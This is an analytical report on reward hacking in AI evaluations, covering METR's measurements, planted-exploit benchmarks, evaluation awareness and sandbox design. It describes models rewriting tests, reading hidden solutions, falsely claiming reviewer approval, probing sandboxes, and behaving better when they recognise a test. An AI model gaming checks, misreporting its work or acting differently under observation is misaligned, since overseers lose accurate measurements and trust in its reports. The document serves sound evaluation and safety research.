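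In an AISI experiment, researchers prompted an agent to find out what it could about its surroundings, and it worked out details such as an employee's name and the cloud provider. The researchers tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found more inventive ways to recover the same information. Because the agent was told to look, the experiment shows how hard the openings were to close rather than how often an agent would seek them out unprompted.

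The two readings partly concern different repairs. If designers can remove a connection, they don't need to know what is wrong with the software at the other end, and the sceptic is right that better engineering would have prevented the attack. If a task needs the connection, they have to make the software behind it safe, and they can't know when they have finished. OpenAI was in that position on 7 July, after it had blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted the evaluations. Someone inspecting the repaired service would have had no particular flaw to point to. The claim that hacking needs an exposed exploit explains what happened the next day, but it would not have helped anyone predict it.

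## How much does hacking in a sandbox tell us about behaviour elsewhere?

Hacking in a sandbox shows that a model will exploit a loophole under at least one set of conditions. People also use sandbox results to judge how capable a model is, how often it will hack in ordinary use, and whether a model that has learned one hack will try others. The evidence is much stronger for some of these inferences than for others, and all of them become less reliable if models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

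### From a score to an ability

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software tasks. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

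METR detected the model cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
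|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Transformer reports that the lowest puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

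Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly twice, fails twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the model had made all ten attempts honestly, its rate could have been anywhere between those figures, because we can't tell from a cheated run whether the model could have solved the task without cheating.

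Leaving out the cheated runs gives two successes in four, or 50%. This assumes the model would have done as well on the runs where it cheated as on the others. If it tends to cheat when it is stuck, 50% is too high. Leaving runs out can also remove most of the evidence, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. If METR missed any successful hacks, they counted as honest successes under all three methods.

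In Dreadnode's experiment with warnings, Kouremetis and colleagues found that models given no warning had an average pass rate of 41.5%, but passed without cheating in only 26.1% of runs. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. But the models passed more puzzles honestly when they were warned, so counting cheated passes as failures probably underestimated their ability.

The sceptic can fairly treat all this as a problem of test design, since a test without loopholes would need no such corrections. An older experiment with robots supports that view. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation programs in a real room with cardboard obstacles and in a simulated copy of the room made from 3D scans. The robot had to stop within 20 centimetres of a given point. The programs made 810 runs, half of them in the real room.

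Kadian and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the programs' simulated and real results. A correlation of 1 would mean that real performance rose in a straight line with simulated performance, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship. The correlation for success rate was 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely.

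One cause was that simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes human control smoother. The programs had learned to take shortcuts by sliding, and the simulator recorded each slide as a straight line, so a robot's recorded path could pass through a wall. A real robot's bump sensors make it stop on contact.

When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success, and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a measure that also rewards short routes. Of 36 pairs of programs, the simulator ranked five in the wrong order, down from nine. They didn't retrain the programs, and the simulated movements were free of random error both before and after, so removing sliding, a spare affordance, made the scores much more informative.

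The size of the improvement is less certain, because Kadian and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation for these nine programs in this one room. The same settings might do worse with new programs or rooms. A high correlation also doesn't mean the simulated scores are right, since the correlation would be 1 even if every program succeeded exactly twice as often in the simulator as in reality.

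Results in more recent robot simulators also correlate strongly with real results. *H2RBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.971 for robots trained only on robot data. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real trials, though its results for opening and closing things are less certain. Both measured task performance rather than how often robots hacked, so they show that a simulator can predict skill well.

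A simulator that is a neural network is harder to repair, because nobody wrote its rules. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, recorded 10,000 plays of a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. They trained a network on these recordings to predict what would happen next, trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions, and tested the agent in the real game. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100.

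In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber couldn't patch these errors one at a time, so they adjusted the simulator's "temperature", which controls how random its predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
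| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so a near-perfect score required no skill. In the real game, the agent did no better than one pressing buttons at random. Raising the temperature made the simulator more random and its errors harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the simulator, so a sandbox can also understate ability.

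Both teams reduced the exploitation without listing every flaw in their simulators. But they could tell which setting was best only by comparing the simulator with a real robot or the real game, which an evaluator who has only a sandbox can't do.

### From a sandbox rate to a deployment rate

The exploits in those two experiments were useless outside the simulator, because real robots don't slide along walls. But a language-model agent's sandbox usually has the same kinds of shell, files and network connection that a company would give it for real work. A trick such as editing a test could therefore work in both places, and the question is how often it would happen.

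The answer depends on how often a task has an opening, how often the agent finds it, and how often the agent then uses it. Multiplying these three rates gives the rate of hacking. In a hypothetical sandbox where 40% of tasks have an opening, an agent that finds a quarter of the openings and uses a fifth of those it finds would hack in 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2% of tasks.

Now suppose that a company uses the same agent in a better-secured system, where only 10% of tasks have an opening. If nothing else changes, the rate falls to 0.5%. But suppose also that the tasks in the sandbox took an hour and the company's take eight. If the agent has a 25% chance of finding an opening in each hour, its chance of finding it within eight hours is

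1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90.

The rate is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8%, almost as high as in the sandbox.

| Setting | Opening present | Found | Used | Rate of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 40% | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| Company, one-hour tasks | 10% | 25% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Company, eight-hour tasks | 10% | 90% | 20% | 1.8% |

An ordinary sandbox measures only the product in the last column. If evaluators plant an opening in every task, the first factor is 100%, so the rate measures how often the agent finds and uses an opening. Evaluators can sometimes separate these two steps using logs, for example when an agent opened an answer file and then did the work itself. If the evaluators tell the agent about the opening, they mostly measure whether the agent uses it, but the hint may also change its behaviour.

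No sandbox measures how many openings the company's system has. Someone would have to inspect that system, and would miss any opening that nobody yet knew about.

A hardened sandbox can also give false reassurance, because even an agent that readily exploits flaws rarely finds one there. If it hacks in 0.5% of runs, evaluators who watch 300 runs have a 22% chance of seeing no hacks.

The third factor isn't a fixed property of the model either. OpenAI's production prompt and harness cut attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. In Thaman's tests, harder tasks raised every model's exploit rate. METR also believes that the prompts in an agent's software and the exact wording of tasks can affect cheating rates. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats an earlier METR report as examples of hacking under particular conditions rather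 than an estimate of how common hacking is.

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by counting hacks in real use, as OpenAI did with calculator hacking. But users' tasks seldom come with a known correct answer to check against, and a monitor may miss kinds of hacks it wasn't designed to find. The rate alone also doesn't determine the harm. AISI argues that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging.

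### From one learned hack to others

A model that learns a hack during training might only repeat that hack, in which case the flaw it exploited matters mainly in environments that share it. But the model might instead become more inclined to look for shortcuts in general, and it could carry that inclination into environments that were built much more carefully.

Several studies suggest that the inclination to hack is at least partly general. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, cite Denison and colleagues (2024) and Taylor and colleagues (2025) for the finding that hacking strategies can carry over to new prompts and evaluation setups. They also cite work, including MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which hacking escalated into wider misbehaviour, such as deception that persisted after training.

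*Countdown-Code* provides a fairly clear example of hacking that carried over to a different task. Its training environment let small models override the program that checked their answers. The researchers then tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and all three hacked more there after training. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate was 3% after it had learned from examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval the models used a different exploit from the one in training: they wrote code that returned the answers expected by the visible tests.

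Hacking doesn't automatically carry over to other settings. In another *Countdown-Code* experiment, it almost stopped when the prompt no longer mentioned the loophole. Overriding a checker is also closely related to writing code to suit the tests.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking also carries over between less similar behaviours. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training a model to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

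Detection generalised less well than hacking did. The same researchers trained an automated auditor on one kind of hack and tested it on others, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on padded answers, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. When one of the two kinds was gaming code, they scored only 0.55 to 0.62. A monitor that catches one kind of hack may therefore miss others that the model has learned.

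Models trained in environments with exploitable flaws do not always learn to hack, though. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with such flaws. The models, mainly Qwen 3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. By contrast, IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploitative behaviour arose spontaneously in almost all of its experiments. In some, models came across an exploit by chance, received a reward for it and then used it more and more.

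The difference may depend on how likely a model is to find the exploit by chance, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model has already tried. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit on each attempt has only a 39% chance of finding it at least once in 5,000 attempts. With a 1 in 100 chance, it would almost certainly find it within 1,000 attempts. EleutherAI's result is therefore somewhat reassuring about small models facing obscure flaws, but more capable models would probably find the same flaws sooner.

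If habits carry over, a hack that depended on a designer's careless mistake is still evidence about the model's later behaviour. But the percentages above come mostly from small models in deliberately exploitable environments, and they don't show how strong the effect is when leading commercial models are trained.

### When experimenters build the opening

Researchers often plant the exploit that they then watch a model use, so critics can object that the results reflect the scenario the researchers built. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a general argument of this kind about research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They work at AISI, which runs such tests itself.

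Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers prompt the behaviour they report in a similar way. In one experiment they discuss, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, then reported that it could strategically underperform. The result could simply mean that the model follows instructions.

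They also object that many studies treat any departure from perfect behaviour as a finding, without a control condition to show how often it would happen anyway. They accept that o3 often tried to rewrite the board in Palisade's chess study, but the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad play. Other scenarios leave the model no acceptable way to reach a goal and then count the unacceptable way as its choice. Such a test shows that a model can produce the behaviour but gives little evidence of how common it would be in less contrived conditions.

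How much hacking in a sandbox tells us about behaviour elsewhere depends on what the experimenters supplied. If they planted an opening without mentioning it, they set how often one was present, but the model still had to find it and decide whether to use it. If they described the opening, they also made it easy to find. If they left no honest way to succeed, as in ImpossibleBench, or asked the model to cheat, they influenced its decision to do so.

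Wu and Tang deliberately left an exploit in their training environment. They trained two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems, giving a reward of 3.5 for a correct program and 0.5 for one that only compiled. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested this. Wu and Tang say this setup made it easy to distinguish hacking from honest work, which is often difficult in real environments. They don't claim that real coding systems are usually set up this way, and they acknowledge that denying access to the tests is generally simpler than the defence they propose.

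Because the researchers controlled the setup, they could watch the hacking develop during training, which a survey of finished runs would have missed. From the first training step, the models often tried to rewrite the tests, but they mostly failed because the new tests still contained checks that their own programs couldn't pass. After about ten steps, the models went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with commands that just printed a message. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions of the training.

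Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to hacking. The exploit was available throughout, so its presence can't explain the timing. This is the kind of controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. It supports a claim about what drives models to use an exploit, but not about how often production systems contain one.

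Planted exploits can also make models look better than they are. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of "honeypots", environments with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and hardly at all in most environments. The next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose flaws nobody had planted. It did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and tailored the program to the test data. From a wider look at the runs, peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

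Real and invented loopholes can also test different abilities. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* compared loopholes from historical regulations with ones planted in synthetic and fictional rules. Models trained by reinforcement learning recovered 61% of the historical loopholes, 52% of the synthetic ones and 52% of the fictional ones. The planted loopholes mainly tested whether a model could identify an exploit, while the historical ones also tested whether it kept adapting after earlier loopholes closed.

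Models trained only on the historical rules did better on both planted sets than models trained directly on those sets, by more than 15 percentage points in the best case. Training on real loopholes evidently helped with artificial ones. This comparison doesn't show that behaviour on artificial loopholes predicts behaviour on real ones, which is the evidence an evaluator using a planted test needs.

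### Models that recognise a test

A test with realistic exploits and good controls can still mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the error could go either way. A model might behave well because it believes it is being watched, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

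Recognising a test can be part of a reward hack, since an agent has to suspect that a grader exists before it can tamper with it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Apollo Research, describes models that reasoned about what the grader would reward and searched for files with names like "grader.py". Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being in a test in 1–2% of cases, and some later experimental models did so in 20.6%.

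Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested whether such reasoning affects behaviour. When they removed a model's reasoning that it was in a test from its records and let it continue, it behaved covertly more often. Covert behaviour decreased when they inserted such reasoning, taken from the model's own records, into cases that had lacked it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning while keeping the situation the same. However, the tests covered hidden rule-breaking in general, not reward hacking specifically.

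In the November 2026 post on Fable 5.2, peralice tested cheating directly by adding one line to the start of a honeypot's prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the line was the most telling of several changes from an earlier experiment. The line may also have worked partly as an instruction to behave well, because it refers to measuring behaviour.

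Other evidence is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But a blatant hazard might both arouse suspicion and make a model more careful, so the suspicion itself may not explain the difference. In one episode, a model received a dangerous instruction to pour something. It reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a test, but decided that the test probably required it to pour, and did so.

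*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes research by Aranguri and Bloom in which awareness of being tested caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were in a test. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently, which could explain why studies of different models disagree.

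Even a moderate effect could distort a measured rate. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and hacks in 5% of the ones it recognises and 30% of the rest. Evaluators will measure 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If the model seldom suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there will be close to 30%, even if the openings are just as common and easy to find. A model that recognises more tests will also appear safer than one that recognises fewer, even if both behave identically in real use.

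Evaluators can't easily correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real use. A higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they look artificial, but the report warns that a model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes models that were trained on invented documents about how evaluations work and then scored as safer on safety tests, without ever mentioning that they were being tested.

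Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to detect when the model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's audit linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse.

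Developers could also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

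## Which affordances should an evaluation expose?

An evaluation should expose the affordances that its purpose requires. Evaluators who want to measure what a model can do should remove every affordance the task doesn't need. If they want to measure whether it cheats, they have to leave it a way to cheat, so the sceptic's advice to close every removable exploit would defeat this kind of test, though it suits the first. If they want to predict how the model will behave in a particular job, they should give it the affordances it would have in that job.

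According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union also agrees that evaluators should specify an evaluation's purpose before they develop a test. They should then decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use.

### Ability, propensity and deployment

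In a test of ability, a hacked success is not evidence that the model can do the task, so evaluators should remove affordances the task doesn't need and void any hacked successes that still occur. CAISI suggests finding and discarding these runs by hand if they are rare, and building an automatic check into the scoring if they are common. Voiding a run doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded honestly, which was METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can often find out by removing the exploit and running the task again.

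A test of ability must also let the model use the tools that honest work requires. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench, its test of attacks on servers, limited agents to the information, files and machines they were given. But people who do this work often download the target's source code to study it. The new instructions allow that and forbid only searching for more information about the vulnerability, such as an analysis or working attack code.

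A test of a model's propensity to reward hack needs exploits that the model can reach and the evaluators can detect. In a perfectly secure sandbox, an honest model and one that would use any exploit would both show no reward hacking. The tasks also need an honest solution, or the test mostly measures what a model does when it has no other way to succeed.

How easily an agent can reach an exploit affects how often it hacks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* gave models text games and a simulated file system that contained the answers. At the easiest level, the prompt included the answer's location. At the hardest, the answer was encrypted and its key was in a separate folder. Models hacked less when the answer was harder to get.

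The length of the test also matters. In another of these experiments, three models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. They often took several games to find the answer file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. A one-game test would have missed many of these hacks.

A test meant to predict behaviour in deployment should match the affordances of deployment, including ones that benchmarks usually lack. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents in real use that merged changes into a project's main version without authorization and falsely claimed that review agents had approved them. If a benchmark only collects finished code and runs tests on it, evaluators would have to add a main version that the agent can merge into and a reviewer it can misrepresent before they could observe these behaviours.

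Evaluation designers can often use simulated affordances instead of real ones. For example, a simulated code-hosting site lets an agent message a reviewer without giving it access to real people, although the agent may behave differently if it notices that the site is fake.

### When one test serves two purposes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tries to measure ability and propensity in the same runs. It reports a hack rate and a "hack-free win rate", the share of games a model won among those in which it didn't hack. Leaving out the hacked games overstates a model's ability if it hacks mostly when it is stuck, as does leaving out the cheated runs in METR's estimate. This is likely, because most models in the study hacked more as the games got harder.

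A low hack rate in a hardened ability test isn't evidence of honesty either. Tests of maximum ability are also a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI points out that the public doesn't get the models in the form it tested in July 2026, and says it can't yet tell how likely the agents' attacks on real people would be in other conditions.

### How Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench plants an opening

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the same planting method to Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents complete through a command line. The version used had 89 tasks and probably contained fewer accidental openings than the original, because its maintainers had revised 28 of the tasks after outside review.

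To imitate an accidental leak, a script adds a folder called "admin" to the agent's file system. The folder holds the reference solution, the tests that will decide the score, and a README that explains what they are. The agent doesn't need the folder to do the task, so it is a spare affordance.

Before the agent starts, the script also installs file watchers, small programs that record every attempt to read or change the planted files. The grader collects these records when the agent finishes, so no person or AI judge has to interpret the run. The same script can add the folder to any task in the same format.

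Five models attempted each task once under each of five prompts. One prompt was the original task description, and the other four added instructions that varied in how specific they were about the opening. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | Nothing added | Avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | Avoid an unnamed information leak | Don't access solution or test files | Don't read the admin folder |
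|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, the vaguest warning roughly halved the rate of file access, and instructions that addressed the exposed files almost eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed the files more often with the vaguest warning than without it, but with fewer than 90 runs per prompt, that increase could be due to chance. Its rate fell sharply only when the prompt mentioned the solution and test files or the folder itself.

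Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because designers can tell an agent not to hack but can't describe openings they don't know about. On that view, the last two columns understate how much models would exploit unknown openings. Most models in those columns obey a rule about a particular file, but such a rule helps only designers who already know the file is there.

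Even a specific rule can be open to interpretation. Under the prompt that forbade reading the admin folder, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts inside it and reasoned that the instruction covered reading them but not running them.

The comparison between models is less controlled than the comparison between prompts. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each ran in their own company's agent software, while the other two shared a third-party system, so some of the differences between models in the table may come from the software.

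### Planted openings and natural ones

File watchers detect access with certainty, but access isn't always cheating. Roth and colleagues say the README marks the folder as off limits, but the text they print describes the files without forbidding anyone to read them. The original task descriptions didn't mention the folder.

In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the planted tests, which contained a full solution, and matched its program to them. It then told the user what it had done and offered to start again without the file. On a different task, Gemini 3.1 Pro copied a planted solution into place after a warning about a leak. Both runs count as hacks in the table. Neither run's success is useful as evidence of programming skill, but Opus 5's openness matters to someone judging whether the model is trustworthy.

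Evaluators can reduce this ambiguity by checking what an agent submits as well as which files it opens. The game version of the method can also flag submissions that contain planted material, which would distinguish a file the agent copied from one it opened and ignored.

A planted opening also measures only one kind of hacking. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other tests. Each of the four hacked between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks on ImpossibleBench, but none hacked more than 2% on EvilGenie, another coding test. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked the most on *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* and the least on ImpossibleBench. In the text games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited planted bugs in 28% of its sessions. Evaluators who plant only one kind of opening could easily rank models in the wrong order.

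If an evaluation uses natural openings, critics can't say the test was staged, and such openings are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. Three leading models were told to find shortcuts without seeing the grader's code, and they found hacks for 409 tasks (22%). Because the models were told to look, this figure measures how many tasks they could hack, not how often they would hack without being asked.

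Natural openings are also harder to work with because evaluators must decide whether an agent that passed had cheated or solved the task. In the audit, the agent passed in 4,848 runs, and the researchers used an AI judge, which classified 75% of these passes as hacks. They checked the first 49 tasks with at least one such verdict by hand and found no false alarms, but this check would not have revealed hacks that the judge missed.

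Records from the evaluation's infrastructure help a detector distinguish a run that used an opening from one in which the opening was merely present. Zheng and colleagues found that a detector that read only the agent's transcript was right 36% of the time, while their own system, which also had the infrastructure records, was right 96% of the time. A transcript leaves out facts such as which folders the sandbox contained and how the grader assembled its inputs.

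CAISI's advice on reviewing transcripts is meant for the same problem. CAISI suggests starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, then having people check the results and refine the criteria. When several reviewer models disagree about a case, the rule is often unclear. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

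According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the center has since contributed several of these lessons to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint guide from AISI, CAISI, METR and Princeton University. The guide also recommends looking for causes outside the model's control, such as unclear instructions or missing tools. AISI doesn't rely on automated review alone and says it reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

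Planted openings can show how well transcript reviewers work. If file watchers record 50 runs in which an agent opened a planted answer, and a transcript reviewer flags 40 of them, the reviewer has caught 80% of these hacks. It may do worse on hacks that use openings nobody planted, since detectors trained on one kind of hack often miss others, but evaluators would have at least one measured error rate.

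A sensible evaluation of a model's propensity to reward hack would use both planted and natural exploits. Planted exploits make it easy to compare models and prompts, while natural ones show whether a model that ignores an obvious folder of answers will also avoid exploiting a weak grader.

### What CAISI and AISI recommend

Most of CAISI's guidance is about keeping ability scores valid. CAISI recommends preventing agents from editing files used in scoring, adding tests they can't see, deleting material that reveals solutions, and patching bugs that allow unintended solutions. It also advises evaluators to state in the prompt exactly the rules they intend to enforce. If a rule is ambiguous, the scores partly measure how each model interpreted it.

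That advice is harder to follow in a test of propensity. A rule against opening solution files makes violations clear, but in Roth and colleagues' experiment a similar rule removed most of the behaviour they wanted to measure. Evaluators can run the test with both a general and a specific prompt, as Roth and colleagues did, or use the instructions real users would give.

CAISI also wants benchmark developers to publish a standard statement of which affordances an agent should have, such as internet access, and which rules belong in its prompt. It saw the need for this after running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, a difference it discovered only by reading transcripts they had posted. Such differences could lead two organisations to publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

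AISI's guidance is mostly about containment. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (what the model can run), host (whether it could break out onto the underlying machine), and network (what it can contact). AISI intends teams to choose a setting on each axis based on the risks of each evaluation. For instance, a coding test might let an agent run any program, but only inside a strongly isolated virtual machine with no outside connection.

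After its agents acted against real people in July 2026, AISI decided that evaluators must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen and tests to confirm that tasks can be solved by the intended route. AISI also says that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. Evaluators can still test propensity under these conditions, for example by leaving a folder of answers open inside a closed sandbox.

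International guidance is less specific about agents. A best-practice document from the ten-member network NAAIMES (2026) leaves sandbox configuration to other publications. One of these is a NIST draft that CAISI opened for public comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### The costs of a bare environment

Hardening cut hacking substantially in Thaman's experiment with no measurable loss of task success, but in ImpossibleBench and KernelBench some repairs also interfered with honest work. AISI built its own sandboxing tools for a similar reason. Some existing sandboxes ran Python code safely but kept the agent from using files or the internet, and AISI notes that evaluators can't easily predict which tools an agent will need in a long task.

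An environment with few tools can also hide a propensity to hack that appears when the agent has better ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened hidden solutions in 7.2% of its sessions in the text games, where it had eight simple file commands. On *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, with a full command line and no added instruction, it did so in 18 of 86 runs, or 21%. The tasks and file locations also differed, so the extra tools may not explain the whole increase, but someone who had seen only the games would have expected a much lower rate.

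### A worked design for a coding evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know how well a model repairs bugs and how often it cheats. Each task gives the agent a bug description, an old copy of a software project and some visible tests. The evaluators list everything the agent could use, mark each item as necessary or unnecessary for the task, and build two versions of the environment.

| Affordance | Status | Hardened version | Open version |
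|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and editing the program | Needed | Available | Available |
| Reading and running the visible tests | Needed | Available | Available |
| Changing the visible tests | Spare | Blocked | Available, with changes recorded |
| The project's later history | Spare | Deleted | Available, with transcripts reviewed for its use |
| A copy of the official fix | Spare | Absent | In a nearby folder with file watchers |
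| Software packages | Needed | Already installed | Already installed |
| Internet connection | Spare | None | None |
| A command for reporting a faulty task | Needed | Available | Available |

Some of these labels depend on the task. Changing the visible tests, for instance, would be needed if the repair included updating them.

In the open version, the grader scores the agent's program using the visible tests as the agent left them. In the hardened version, the grader uses clean copies of those tests and additional hidden ones. The evaluators also run the hidden tests on work from the open version to check whether the program works.

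Before testing any model, the evaluation's designers check that each task is solvable in both versions. The official fix should pass, and so should a different correct repair, since a grader can easily become too strict. The unrepaired program should fail. Someone should also solve a sample of the tasks using only the hardened version's tools, in case it lacks something needed for honest work.

The reporting command lets the agent stop honestly if a task turns out to be faulty. A report counts as a failure in the ability score but not as a hack. The evaluators want the two versions to differ only in their openings, so they use the same prompt and agent software in both. Both versions must also include the reporting command, because permission to stop greatly reduced cheating by some models in ImpossibleBench.

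They then run the model once on each of 300 tasks in each version. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Result | Open version | Hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed according to the grader | 180 (60%) | 159 (53%) |
| Passed without hacking | 144 (48%) | 156 (52%) |
| Hacked or tried to hack | 45 (15%) | 3 (1%) |

The best estimate of the model's ability is 52%. The open version's 60% includes hacked passes, and the 48% that remains without them is probably too low, because the model could have solved some of the tasks on which it cheated. The 15% measures the model's tendency to use these openings under this prompt. The three hacks in the hardened version must have used something the evaluators overlooked, so they should read those transcripts closely.

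The company should publish both hack rates with the list of affordances and a breakdown by affordance. A customer whose system has writable tests but no leaked solutions could then look at the rate for writable tests, since an overall figure of 15% or 1% would be misleading.

If the hardened version had produced no hacks at all, the evaluators still couldn't report a rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no hacks in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

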